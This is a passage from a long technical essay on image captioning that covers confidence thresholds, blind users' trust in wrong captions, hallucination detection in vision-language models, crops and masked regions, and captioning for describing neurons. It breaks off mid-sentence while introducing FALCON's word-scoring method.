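The signal may also depend on how the model was trained. Shalev and colleagues trained with maximum likelihood. In the earlier example of the red car in water, a second stage of training on CIDEr roughly doubled the typical word's probability, but the caption was still wrong. A confidence threshold chosen before that stage would be useless afterward, and the ranking of images might change too.

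### What a score of 0.77 means for a user

An AUROC of 0.77 means that a randomly chosen familiar image outscores a randomly chosen unfamiliar crop 77% of the time. But an application receives one image at a time, so it needs a threshold score below which it rejects an image. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 3% of familiar images would reject only about 20% of the crops, and one that rejects 80% of the crops would also reject about 42% of familiar images. By contrast, a threshold on Top-Down's score rejected 80% of compressed photographs and less than 3% of familiar images.

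Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 images are crops of unknown objects. At the 3% threshold, the application withholds 20 captions of crops and 27 of familiar photographs, so more than half of the captions it withholds are false alarms. The other 80 captions of crops reach the user.

Blind users often can't check a caption against the picture and ignore it if it's bad, as sighted users can. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, interviewed six people with little or no sight as they read 14 tweets with images. A Microsoft service had captioned most of the images, and four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had written the captions, warned them that some would be wrong, and explained the captions' confidence statements.

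Participants mostly believed the captions anyway. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that opponents "may say our best days are behind us". The photograph showed Clinton walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, and began with a warning that the system wasn't really confident. One participant made sense of it by imagining an older man on the skateboard, and would probably have shared the tweet. This participant had claimed to trust captions only about half the time and to check photographs with a daughter before sharing them. Another said, "I have to trust them because I don't have any form of reference".

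The team then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people and ten tweets. Four of the captions clashed with their tweets, and all four were at least partly wrong. The service's confidence was low for three of these:

| What the image showed | Caption | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a poem | A person on a surfboard in a skate park | 5% |
| Two statues of David | A person holding a tennis racquet | 10% |
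| Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage | A man doing a skateboard trick at night | 23% |
| An alligator on a golf course | A horse standing on a lush green field | 98% |

A confidence threshold of 50% would have blocked the first three captions but not the one about the horse. The researchers picked these tweets to cover extreme cases, so the table doesn't give an error rate. It does show that a wrong caption can get a high confidence score, in this case probably because the golf course looked so much like a field with a horse.

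Wording made some difference. Half the participants read statements that stressed success ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and the other half read statements that stressed error ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). Trust in the clashing captions averaged 2.0 on a three-point scale in the first group and 1.8 in the second. The second group also found the clashing captions less helpful for understanding the image (3.4 against 3.8 out of 5) and the fitting ones more helpful (4.0 against 3.8). Whether the statement used percentages or words made no significant difference.

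These effects are small. The reported confidence level mattered even less, with average trust of 2.00 for high-confidence captions and 1.96 for low-confidence ones. MacLeod and colleagues recommend stressing possible error, which seems right, but many people evidently still believe a wrong caption when it starts with a hedge. Withholding captions with low confidence scores looks safer.

### Confidence in vision-language models

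Newer research mostly tries to detect wrong words or answers, so its AUROCs instead measure the chance that a correct item gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Output word probabilities are a modest guide here too. *Benchmarking Out of Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering* (2024) had already found that an answer's confidence alone was often a poor sign of unfamiliar input.

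Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, tested seven vision-language models on four sets of questions about images. Their baseline was entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w), added up over all words w

Entropy averaged over an answer separated correct answers from incorrect ones with AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.65. One reason is that a model's language prior alone can make it confident. For example, a model shown a blue orange and asked its colour may answer "orange" with high confidence.

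The team's remedy resembles the finding about nouns and adjectives but doesn't require identifying parts of speech. It compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the image, and measures how much attention the model gives the image when generating each word. Words that depend more on the image count for more in the average. This raised the AUROCs to between 0.63 and 0.69, a consistent improvement that still leaves many errors undetected.

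A whole-sentence score can also miss a small mistake. *Simple Token Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (2024) gives the example of "A red bird is next to a blue berry" for a picture of a blue bird next to a red berry. Every word in the caption matches something in the picture, so a score for how well the sentence matches the image can be high. A captioning model's confidence in each word was a better measure of whether such captions were correct.

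But the model's confidence in a word depends on nearby words as well as the image. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports that a vision-language model had higher entropy when it wrote hallucinated nouns, but also that nouns after "The" had much lower entropy than nouns after other articles. A single entropy threshold for all nouns would therefore partly detect which article came before the noun.

Attention can also help detect hallucinated objects. In *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided each image into semantic classes, such as dog, sofa and floor, and measured how evenly a word's attention was spread over them. Their scale runs from 0, when all the attention goes to one class, to 1, when every class gets the same share. With four classes, shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.42. Attention tended to be more scattered for hallucinated objects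 than for real ones. Combined with the total attention to the image, this measure detected hallucinated objects in descriptions of COCO photographs with an AUROC of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 0.757 for the 13B version. Measures based only on output probabilities did worse.

The total amount of attention is an unreliable signal, however. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found in *HaloProbe* that real objects receive more attention on average, but that hallucinated objects usually receive as much or more at the same position in a description. Attention to the image declines as a description gets longer, and hallucinated objects tend to come late. Some of the apparent success of attention-based detectors may therefore come from the position of the word.

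*HaloProbe* uses position openly instead. One small network estimates from attention and word probabilities how likely an object is to be real, after training on data balanced so that position gives nothing away. Call its estimate f. A second network makes an estimate, g, from only the object's position and how often the description repeats it. The combined probability that the object is real is

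p = f g / [f g + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

Suppose f is 0.4, which slightly favours a hallucination. The combined probability is 0.86 early in the description, where g might be 0.9, and drops to 0.5 later, where g might be 0.6.

This detector reached an AUROC of 0.935 on LLaVA-1.5 7B, far above the untrained measures. Much of its usefulness comes from where an object is mentioned in the description and how often it is repeated. When Zohrabi and colleagues used the detector to clean up descriptions, 19.4% still contained an invented object. That figure rose to 36.1% without the position and repetition features, but only to 22.0% without the detailed attention features. A ten-word COCO caption provides much less position and repetition information, since it has no late paragraphs and seldom repeats an object. The detector was also trained on COCO photographs and their object labels and tested on other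 COCO photographs, so its AUROC is weak evidence of how well it would work on cartoons or crops.

A detector could identify unfamiliar images by comparing them with familiar ones, without using the caption. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, did this for classifiers such as CLIP, which often give high scores to wrong labels. They estimated the normal range of image features for each class from as few as ten training images per class, then flagged images that fell outside the range for their predicted label. This caught more errors than the classifiers' own scores. A captioning model has no fixed list of labels, so the detector would need another way to choose which familiar images to use for comparison.

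*VL-Calibration* (2026) comes closer to testing captions directly. It had Qwen3-VL-4B write 1,500 detailed captions, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged whether each was correct. When the masking ratio was above 0.65, a measure of visual certainty based on masking the image detected wrong captions better than the strongest existing measure. Even when the model's confidence in its reasoning was highest, its visual confidence ranged from 0.3 to 1.0. A single overall score would hide that difference, much as high confidence in "frisbee" hides the doubt about the dog.

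## What changes when the input is a crop or a masked region?

A crop or a mask can make even a familiar object hard to caption. Shalev and colleagues couldn't show why, because they used crops of unknown objects, which changed the object and the framing together. A bad caption for a region has three likely causes: the input looks unlike a training photograph, it lacks the context needed to recognise the object, or the model recognises the object but describes the scene around it.

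Cropping or masking a region makes it look unfamiliar to the model. Many encoders take images 224 pixels wide, so a crop 60 pixels wide must be enlarged almost fourfold. The enlarged crop is blurry, shows its subject at an unusual scale and cuts off objects that extend past its edge. Masking the pixels around a region instead leaves a large area of solid black or white, which few everyday photographs have.

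Missing context can cause mistakes even on a sharp crop. In *Grasp Any Region*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show a frog-shaped slipper that an earlier, crop-based model described as a real frog. The surrounding bedroom would have made clear that it was a slipper. They also test whether models can tell a mirror reflection from a physical object, which may not be possible from the region's pixels alone.

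A model can describe the wrong thing even within a crop, because a rectangular box around an object usually includes some background. *RegionBLIP* (2023) reports that the background easily affected BLIP-2's captions of crops, so the team painted it white before asking the model to identify the object. Parts of objects are especially difficult. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) points out that a part may be impossible to identify without the rest of the object, but when the whole object is visible, the model may easily overlook the part and describe the whole.

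A tighter crop leaves less of the scene for the model to describe, but it also removes context. Using the full image keeps that context but makes the model more likely to describe the whole scene instead of the region.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar objects, each in a full photograph and in a crop | Whether tight framing does harm when the object is well known |
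| The same crop at several sizes | Scale and blur, with the content unchanged |
| A tight crop and a wider one | Context, although the scale changes too |
| A full image with the region marked and the same image unmarked | Whether the model uses the mark at all |
| Features taken from a crop and from the same region of the full image, with the same encoder and decoder | The combined effect of context and the crop's appearance |
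| Captions of the same crop by people and by a model | Whether the crop still contains enough information |

Researchers often compare a model's caption for a crop with its caption for the full image with the region marked, but the results are hard to interpret because switching between these inputs changes all three possible causes at once. If the model does worse on the crop, the crop may lack necessary context or look unlike the training images. If it does better, the model may have been describing the whole scene when given the full image, or the region may have been too small there to provide enough detail.

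A correct caption doesn't prove that the model used the region, because the model may have inferred the object from its surroundings. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a check for this, which is to erase the object, fill in the background and see whether the model still detects it. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) does the reverse, removing the scene and testing what a model can infer about it from the object alone. This matters for crops because a model that associates frisbees with parks might mention a park when the crop shows only a frisbee.

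### Describing a region without cutting it out

The method in *One Patch to Caption Them All* selects the region only after the encoder has processed the full image. The encoder divides an image of 518 × 518 pixels into 37 × 37 patches and produces a vector for each. The method then averages the vectors of the patches under the region:

v_R = (1/|S|) Σ vᵢ, added up over the patches i in S

Here S is the set of patches and |S| is its size. For a box that touches five columns and four rows of patches, v_R is the average of 20 vectors. The average leaves out the patches around the box, but it can still include information from them, because attention in the encoder passes information between patches. The bedroom can therefore influence the slipper's features.

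A single patch may hold much of the information needed to caption a whole image. The model scored 55.5 CIDEr when it captioned whole COCO photographs from the central patch alone, compared with 69.2 from a plain average of all 1,369 patches. It surely helps that the main subject is often in the middle, but the patch covers less than a thousandth of the image.

The decoder learns from text alone. A text encoder turns a caption into a vector, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the caption from it. To caption an image this way, the image's vector has to resemble the vector of a suitable sentence. In practice, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate parts of the space, so the main version of the method replaces the region's vector with a weighted blend of stored caption vectors m₁, m₂ and so on:

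v_new = Σ αⱼ mⱼ, with αⱼ proportional to exp(mⱼ · v_R / 0.01)

The weights αⱼ add up to one. A caption whose similarity to the region is 0.02 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times the weight, so the most similar captions count for far more than the rest.

The decoder's training text and the stored captions both came from COCO, which supplied over half a million sentences about whole photographs. The decoder never learned from descriptions of regions, so any ability to caption them must come mainly from the visual features. COCO's wording also seems to lower the quality of region captions, since training the decoder on 5.6 million web captions instead raised the CIDEr score on regions from 31.9 to 34.1.

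### What the patch method gains

The 31.9 comes from Visual Genome, whose photographs have boxes with short human descriptions of what is inside. In the main comparison, captioners that received crops of these boxes scored about 20 to 29. A supplementary test also gave three of them the full photograph without telling them which box to describe. These are the CIDEr scores for the versions with a finer-grained CLIP encoder, next to patch-based versions with similar decoding methods:

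| Decoding method | Full photograph, box ignored | Crop of the box | Patches under the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCap | 19.1 | 24.6 | 31.9 |
| ViECap | 23.8 | 27.1 | 30.3 |
| MeaCap | 23.4 | 30.5 | 31.9 |

The patch method's advantage over crops depends heavily on the decoding method, ranging from 1.4 to 7.3 points. Captioners that ignored the box still got 60–79% of the patch method's score. Many boxes probably surround the main objects in the photograph, so a caption of the whole scene shares words with the description of the box. CIDEr on Visual Genome is therefore a weak test of whether a model describes the requested region, and a gap of a few points may reflect a larger difference in how relevant the captions are to the region.

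*One Patch to Caption Them All* also introduces a test that uses mouse traces, recorded as people moved a pointer over COCO photographs while describing them aloud. The patch method scored 27.9, while captioners that saw the full photograph and ignored the trace scored 20.5 to 24.3. On captions of whole COCO photographs, the patch method did about as well as DeCap (88.5 against 87.4), but only when it gave more weight to the patches that received the most attention.

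### Context alone is not enough

The patch method works well only with some vision backbones, the pretrained encoders that supply the patch vectors. These are the CIDEr scores on the Visual Genome boxes, all with the DeCap style of decoding:

| Backbone | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 10.9 |
| INViTE | 16.8 |
| SigLIP2 | 19.8 |
| DenseCLIP | 19.9 |
| DINO.txt | 23.4 |
| Talk2DINO | 31.9 |

With ordinary CLIP patches, the method scores far below the 19.1 that a CLIP captioner gets by ignoring the box. The encoder processes the full image in both cases, so keeping the context can't be enough. CLIP's training matches one summary vector for the whole image with a sentence, but doesn't require each patch's vector to match words for what the patch shows. DINOv2, the image encoder behind the last two backbones, was trained on images without text and represents local content much better. Talk2DINO connects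 it to language by mapping CLIP's text vectors into the space of DINOv2's patches.

The crop and patch methods therefore differ in backbone as well as context. Encoding the crops with Talk2DINO too, and using the same decoder, would separate the two effects, but the published results on Visual Genome boxes don't include that test. *Region-Based Representations Revisited* (2024) likewise reports that averaging full-image features inside a mask often works better for recognition than encoding crops with CLIP. That result supports the approach, but it also leaves unclear whether the advantage comes from the context or the backbone.

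### Enlarging the same crop

A test of input size gives better evidence that a crop's appearance matters. The CLIP captioners in *One Patch to Caption Them All* normally received crops enlarged to 224 pixels. Enlarging the crops to 592 pixels instead lowered CIDEr on the Visual Genome boxes by 26–30%, from 24.6 to 17.2 for DeCap, 27.1 to 20.2 for ViECap and 30.5 to 21.3 for MeaCap. The same change lowered the three captioners' scores on whole COCO photographs by only 3–6%.

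The crops showed the same things at both sizes, so missing context can't explain the drop. CLIP learned from images at 224 pixels, so 592 is unusual for any input, but the drop was much smaller for whole photographs. The difference may come from how much detail each patch contains. This version of CLIP divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. For a crop that was originally 60 pixels wide, each patch is about 4 original pixels wide at the smaller size and fewer than 2 at the larger one, which makes it almost a plain blur. For a photograph originally 640 pixels wide, each patch is still about 17 original pixels wide at the larger size.

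The test shows that appearance alone can make captions of crops much worse, but the size of this effect at the usual 224 pixels is still unknown.

### Marking the region instead of cropping

With a large vision-language model, a user can draw a red box on the full image and ask for a caption of what is inside. *One Patch to Caption Them All* compares this with cropping for three models. These are the CIDEr scores:

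| Model | Visual Genome boxes, marked | Visual Genome boxes, cropped | COCO mouse traces, marked | COCO mouse traces, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 25.3 | 15.1 | 21.2 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 19.1 | 11.9 | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 10.8 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 7.6 |

For single boxes, marking was better by 7 to 10 points. Marking was also better for all three models on a second metric that depends less on exact wording. For traces the difference was small, perhaps because a rectangular crop around a curving trace includes a lot that the speaker didn't point at.

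When the request covered several boxes, cropping scored higher for LLaVA-OneVision (75.9 against 72.2) and Qwen2.5-VL (68.6 against 59.6). The crop had to enclose all the boxes, so it kept more of the scene. The reference sentences for this task were also COCO's captions of the whole photographs, so a description of the scene was close to the reference.

The team attributes the poor results on single crops to missing context, which is plausible, but the instructions also differed. The model had to caption the marked region in a marked image, but for a crop it had to caption "the provided image", which may have encouraged a fuller scene description. The scores are also weak evidence of which of the three models is best. On whole COCO photographs, Qwen3-VL had the lowest CIDEr of the three (19.4) but the highest CLIPScore (0.853), so its wording probably differs a lot from the reference captions.

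Adding a mask doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP with an extra mask input, was trained on regions paired with text. With DeCap-style decoding, though, the mask seems to have had almost no effect on its caption scores. It scored 19.1 on the Visual Genome boxes and 21.3 on the COCO traces, the same as the CLIP captioner that ignored the regions.

Training a model on regions can reverse the ranking of crops and marked images, so that crops do better. *Describe Anything* compared versions of its model that took different inputs. Accuracy was 48.7% with the full image and its mask, 60.1% with a tight crop, and 65.4% with a crop that included some surroundings.

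### Learning from regions instead of whole photographs

An older experiment comes closer to separating the effect of training from the effect of context. Johnson, Karpathy and Li (2015), in *DenseCap*, gave three models the true boxes from Visual Genome and scored their descriptions with METEOR, which here runs from 0 to 1:

| Training data | Visual input for each region | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole COCO photographs and captions | Crop | 0.209 |
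| Visual Genome regions and descriptions | Crop | 0.272 |
| Visual Genome regions and descriptions | Features from the full image | 0.305 |

The first two models have the same design and used nearly the same photographs, but one was trained on captions of whole images and the other on descriptions of regions. Training on region descriptions accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. The rest came with the switch to features from the full image, and Johnson and colleagues attribute it to context outside the region. But their full model also learned to find and describe regions in a single training process, so context may not explain all of the remaining gain.

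The larger gain also has two possible sources. Training on crops gets the model used to how they look, and training on region descriptions teaches it what to write. Visual Genome's descriptions include short phrases such as "red light" and "mane of a zebra", while COCO's sentences describe a whole scene, such as a street or a safari. A model that recognised the zebra's mane could still lose points for describing the whole zebra.

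More recent captioners show how much wording can matter. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Segment and Caption Anything*, tested existing models on crops from Visual Genome, some of them with and without extra training on COCO captions:

| Model | CIDEr without COCO training | CIDEr with COCO training | Noun overlap without | Noun overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, 2.7B | 59.7 | 30.4 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
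| BLIP-2, 6.7B | 56.6 | 30.4 | 26.7 | 29.7 |
| GIT-large | 68.8 | 71.8 | 24.5 | 28.9 |

Noun overlap is the number of nouns that the caption and the reference share, as a percentage of all the different nouns in either, so it falls if a caption misses a noun or adds an extra one. Training on COCO roughly halved BLIP-2's CIDEr but left noun overlap unchanged in the smaller model and raised it in the larger one. CIDEr probably fell because BLIP-2 began to write longer, COCO-style sentences, which CIDEr-D penalises when the references are short phrases, and not because it became worse at recognising what was in the crops. GIT-large improved on both measures.

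Huang, Wang and colleagues suspect that crops lose context and differ from the captioners' training images in resolution and content, but they don't test these explanations separately. Models trained on Visual Genome's regions scored 142 to 150 in the same comparison. Part of their large lead must come from learning the style of Visual Genome's descriptions.

### Hiding a third of the image

Masking part of a scene can also show how much a caption depends on it. The black boxes in "See or Guess" covered individual objects. *Comparing Visual Reasoning in Humans and AI* (Murlidaran, Wang and Eckstein, 2021) masked much larger areas and compared a captioning model with people. The study used three versions of each of 46 film stills of social situations, with a soft-edged black window over a different third of the image in each version. Forty-five people each described one version of every still,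 giving about 15 descriptions per version. OSCAR, a model pretrained on 6.5 million image-text pairs and then fine-tuned for captioning, generated one caption per version.

Murlidaran and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, to measure how much the descriptions changed. On their scale, random pairs of sentences average 0 and identical sentences score 1. People's descriptions of the covered stills scored 0.27 against descriptions of the uncovered ones, and OSCAR's scored 0.42. They conclude that the masks affected OSCAR less than they affected people.

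That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two scores have different baselines. The team compared OSCAR's captions with OSCAR's own caption of the unmasked still, but compared people's descriptions with those of five other people. Two people's descriptions of an unmasked still agreed at only 0.36 on average across the full collection of 500 stills, so the masks lowered the human score by roughly 0.09. If OSCAR always gives the same caption for the same image, its score without a mask would be 1, and the masks lowered it by 0.58. Different people phrase the same thing differently, so this doesn't prove that the masks affected OSCAR more, but it removes the evidence that they affected it less. Scoring OSCAR's captions of both masked and unmasked stills against the human descriptions would be fairer.

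The team also split the people into two groups and found that mostly the same stills were difficult for both, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between people and OSCAR was only 0.045, not significantly different from zero. OSCAR's scores varied more with the position of the mask than people's did. Murlidaran and colleagues suggest that people gather information from across the scene, while OSCAR may depend on particular objects or places. OSCAR's scores are noisier than the human averages because it wrote only one caption per version, which would weaken the correlation somewhat.

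A black window removes information and also makes the image look strange, so the experiment doesn't show which effect changed OSCAR's captions. It also doesn't test whether a model describes the right part of an image, because OSCAR wasn't asked to describe a particular region.

### Cropping on purpose

With very large images, cropping can help more than it hurts. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks its input to 336 pixels across, so in an image 3,840 pixels wide, an object 300 pixels wide becomes about 26 pixels wide. Cropping the object first keeps almost all of its detail. Cropping recovers much less detail when the crop is only 60 pixels wide and comes from an ordinary photograph, and enlarging such a crop blurs it without adding detail.

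Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images*, built a system that uses crops to add detail to a caption of the full image. A vision-language model first captions the full image. GPT-4o then lists the objects in the caption and suggests others that often appear with them, and three object detectors check which are in the image. The captioning model describes a crop of each newly found object. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites the caption to include these descriptions and to remove any object that none of the detectors found.

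The team tested the system on 266 crowded images, each 3,840 × 2,160 pixels. Another vision-language model scored the captions from 0 to 1:

| Captioning model | Input size | First caption | Final caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 224 pixels | 0.634 | 0.695 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 pixels | 0.679 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2-VL | Flexible | 0.826 | 0.840 |

Qwen2-VL, which loses less detail when it processes a large image, improved least, which fits the idea that crops help by restoring detail. But the experiment didn't test the method without crops, so some or all of the gain could come from the detectors and the rewriting. The added detail can also be wrong. In one example, the final caption identified a blue race car as a Fiat Abarth 1300 GT, but it was a Fiat 124 Coupe.

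The system also avoids the usual problems with crops. The detectors have already named the object, and GPT-4o receives the object's position and the caption of the full scene. A COCO-trained model that gets only the crop has none of this information.

Systems for reading text in images also try to make up for the context that cropping removes. *TextCoT* (2024) reports that zooming in on the relevant area made LLaVA-1.5 much better at answering questions about text. The crop lost the overall context, however, so the method adds a caption of the full image. *Text-VQA Aug* (2025) captions each object crop separately and then joins the captions, because each covers only its own part of the scene. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) trains a model to choose where to crop and keeps some of the surroundings, because the model needs the unit to interpret a number and the axis to interpret a mark on a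 chart. The selected areas cover almost a third of the image on average.

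## Why did researchers describing neurons collect their own region captions?

Researchers who study how vision networks work often need captions for regions that nobody would normally photograph or describe, such as the edges of round objects. A neuron in such a network computes a number, called its activation, for each image or for each position in it. To find out what a neuron detects, researchers collect the image regions that activate it most and describe what those regions share. A captioning model could write these descriptions for thousands of neurons, but one trained on COCO has learned to describe whole scenes.

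Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, describe a neuron that responds to patches of grass near animals but not to other grass. "A sheep standing in a field" might be a good COCO caption for a photograph that activates this neuron, but it would describe the neuron poorly.

They represent a neuron by the inputs that activate it strongly:

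E = {x : f(x) > η}

where f(x) is the neuron's activation for input x and η is a threshold. In practice they keep the 15 images with the highest activation. A mask on each image marks the positions where the activation is in the top 1% for that neuron. The description has to fit what is under all 15 masks, which may be a colour or a texture instead of an object.

### An ordinary captioning model on groups of images

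Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, had already tried an off-the-shelf captioning model on a related problem, describing groups of similar images. They formed the groups with two networks trained on images without labels. They used each network's features to divide ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into 3,000 groups.

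The captioning model wrote one sentence per image. To describe a group, the method picked the sentence s with the lowest value of

(average distance from s to the group's other captions) − (average distance from s to captions outside the group)

Sentences with similar meanings have a small distance, so the chosen caption is typical of its own group and unlike the captions of others.

Laina and colleagues tested descriptions by showing people a description with two images, one from the group and one from elsewhere, and asking which image it fitted. Guessing would be right half the time. People were right 79–99% of the time with automatic descriptions and 78–99% with human ones, depending on how closely the groups matched ImageNet's labels.

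These results look very good, but even a vague or partly wrong description can be enough to rule out an unrelated image. The appendix to Laina and colleagues' paper shows a group of images that seem to share felt material, which the system described as "tennis ball", and a group of black circles, which it described as "cup of coffee". According to the team, the system describes the most prominent object instead because captioning datasets contain very few descriptions of textures and patterns.

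The captioning model in this study was trained on Conceptual Captions (a web dataset also called CC3M) rather than COCO. The felt and circles examples therefore show a weakness of object-centred captions in general. Hernandez and colleagues also note that the descriptions missed low-level features the images shared.

### Asking people about the highlighted regions

Hernandez and colleagues decided that neither COCO nor Conceptual Captions was suitable for training a model to describe neurons. They write that captions in these datasets "only focus on scene-level details about a single image". A neuron's description has to cover regions from several images, and any visual detail might matter. The team based this judgment on the content of the captions and didn't train the same model on COCO to see how it would perform.

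The researchers collected their own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, by having three people describe each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. Four of the networks classify images, two generate them, and one learned from images without labels.

The workers saw a neuron's 15 images with the active regions highlighted. Their instructions were to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions" in one sentence, without mentioning that they were describing highlighted regions. Their descriptions include phrases such as "bright glowing areas" and "the legs of animals", and average about 4.5 words, whereas COCO captions had a minimum of eight.

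Annotators found it harder to agree in the new task, though. For one neuron, the three descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". Agreement between annotators, measured by BERTScore, averaged only 0.17 to 0.27 across the seven networks. Some neurons may not have a single feature that people can name, and more captions wouldn't help with those.

### Pooling the features under a mask

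Hernandez and colleagues trained a system called MILAN on these descriptions. Its decoder is essentially the one from Show, Attend and Tell, an early attention model. The main changes are to the training text and the decoder's input.

MILAN's encoder, an ImageNet classifier, processes each full image. The system then shrinks the mask to the size of each feature map and uses it to select features:

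pooled feature = Σ m(p) × g(p), added up over all positions p

Here m(p) is the value of the mask at position p, and g(p) is the value of one feature there. Suppose a feature has the values 0.2, 0.5 and 4.0 at three positions, and the mask is 1 at the first two and 0 at the third. The pooled feature is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, because the 4.0 is outside the mask and is multiplied by 0.

MILAN does this at five depths of the encoder and joins the results into one vector per image. The shallow layers supply information about colours and edges, and the deep ones about objects and scenes. The decoder's attention then moves between the 15 images instead of parts of a single image.

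As in the patch method, the features under the mask can still include information about the surroundings. This helps when describing a neuron that responds to grass near animals, but it also lets the model describe the wrong part of the image.

### Choosing descriptions by pointwise mutual information

Even a model trained on descriptions of regions can prefer vague phrases, because many neurons fit them. MILAN reduces this effect of the language prior by using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more probable a description becomes once the regions are known:

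pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here d is a description and E is the neuron's set of regions. The captioning model estimates the first term, and a separate language model, trained only on the text of MILANNOTATIONS, estimates the second. A description scores highly if it is much more probable for these regions than for neurons in general.

Subtracting the whole prior causes a new problem, because it also penalises common words such as "the" and so favours ungrammatical phrases. Hernandez and colleagues therefore subtract only part of it:

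score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

Some invented probabilities show the effect:

| Description | Probability given the regions | Probability for any neuron | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.05 | 0.02 | −3.00 | −2.21 | 0.92 |
| dog noses | 0.03 | 0.0001 | −3.51 | −1.66 | 5.70 |
| noses dog snout | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | −9.21 | −5.53 | 9.21 |

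With no correction, the vague "animals" wins. With the full correction, the garbled phrase wins. The partial correction picks "dog noses".

MILAN also guards against garbled phrases by limiting the candidates. Beam search first finds 50 descriptions that are probable given the regions, and the score only reorders them. So the correction can't produce "felt material" if the captioning model didn't generate it. A COCO-trained model would probably fail to generate a suitable description for many neurons, since its candidates would mostly be sentences about scenes.

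### What the comparison with "ordinary captioning" measures

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks whose neurons they had left out of the training data. They compared it with two older methods, which choose from fixed sets of labels, and with a version of MILAN that skips the correction for the prior. These are the BERTScores against the human descriptions:

| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | NetDissect | MILAN without the correction | MILAN |
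|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The correction helped on all four networks, by at most 0.08 and by only 0.01 on the ResNet trained on Places, a dataset of scenes.

The paper calls the version without the correction "ordinary image captioning", which is easy to misread because that version also learned from MILANNOTATIONS and received masked features from 15 images. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of reordering the candidates, not how a COCO-trained captioning model would have done or how much the new descriptions helped.

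MILAN's scores are higher than the agreement between annotators, but this doesn't mean it describes neurons better than people do. In the tests on unseen neurons, its descriptions average 2.7 words and use about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600 in the human descriptions. A short, typical phrase can be fairly close to all three human descriptions of a neuron even when those descriptions are far from each other.

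MILAN also did worse on neurons unlike those it was trained on. For neurons in the image generators, it scored about 0.5 when its training data included other neurons from the same generator, and 0.34 when it was trained only on neurons from classifiers. The amount of training data also differed, so the drop isn't entirely due to unfamiliar neurons. Still, even when researchers collect their own region captions, the training regions need to resemble the regions the model will describe.

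### Noodles, athletes and a useful error rate

Some of MILAN's mistakes look much like those of COCO-trained models. It described a neuron that responds to yellow and green things, including brass instruments, as "noodle dishes". It described another, which a person had labeled "sea life", as "similar color patterns", which may be true but is vague. It described a neuron that responds to the crowd in sports photographs as "athletes".

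The last mistake is the most relevant here. The highlighted regions showed the crowd, but MILAN described the athletes elsewhere in the photographs, even though it was trained on descriptions of highlighted regions and received a mask for each image. Hernandez and colleagues give only examples of this mistake, so its frequency is unknown.

Imperfect descriptions can still help researchers study a network. In one experiment, the team trained a classifier on photographs of ten kinds of object, and half of the photographs had the correct label written in a corner. The classifier was 69.9% accurate on photographs without misleading text, but only 58.8% accurate on test photographs with random labels, most of which were wrong.

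MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Removing 13 of these raised accuracy on the mislabelled photographs by 4.9 points. The team used such photographs to decide how many neurons to remove, and when it didn't, the gain was 3.1 points. Choosing from all the neurons in the same way, without the descriptions, raised accuracy by less than 1 point. For this purpose, the descriptions only had to show which neurons respond to writing, so confusing brass instruments with noodles wouldn't have mattered.

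### Borrowing captions from the web

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, avoided collecting descriptions. Their system, FALCON, crops the part of each image that most activates a neuron. It then uses CLIP to search LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-text pairs, for the five captions closest to each crop. People wrote those captions about whole images, but with so many to choose from, some may fit a small crop.

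FALCON doesn't use the captions as sentences. It extracts their nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases and gives each word w a score:

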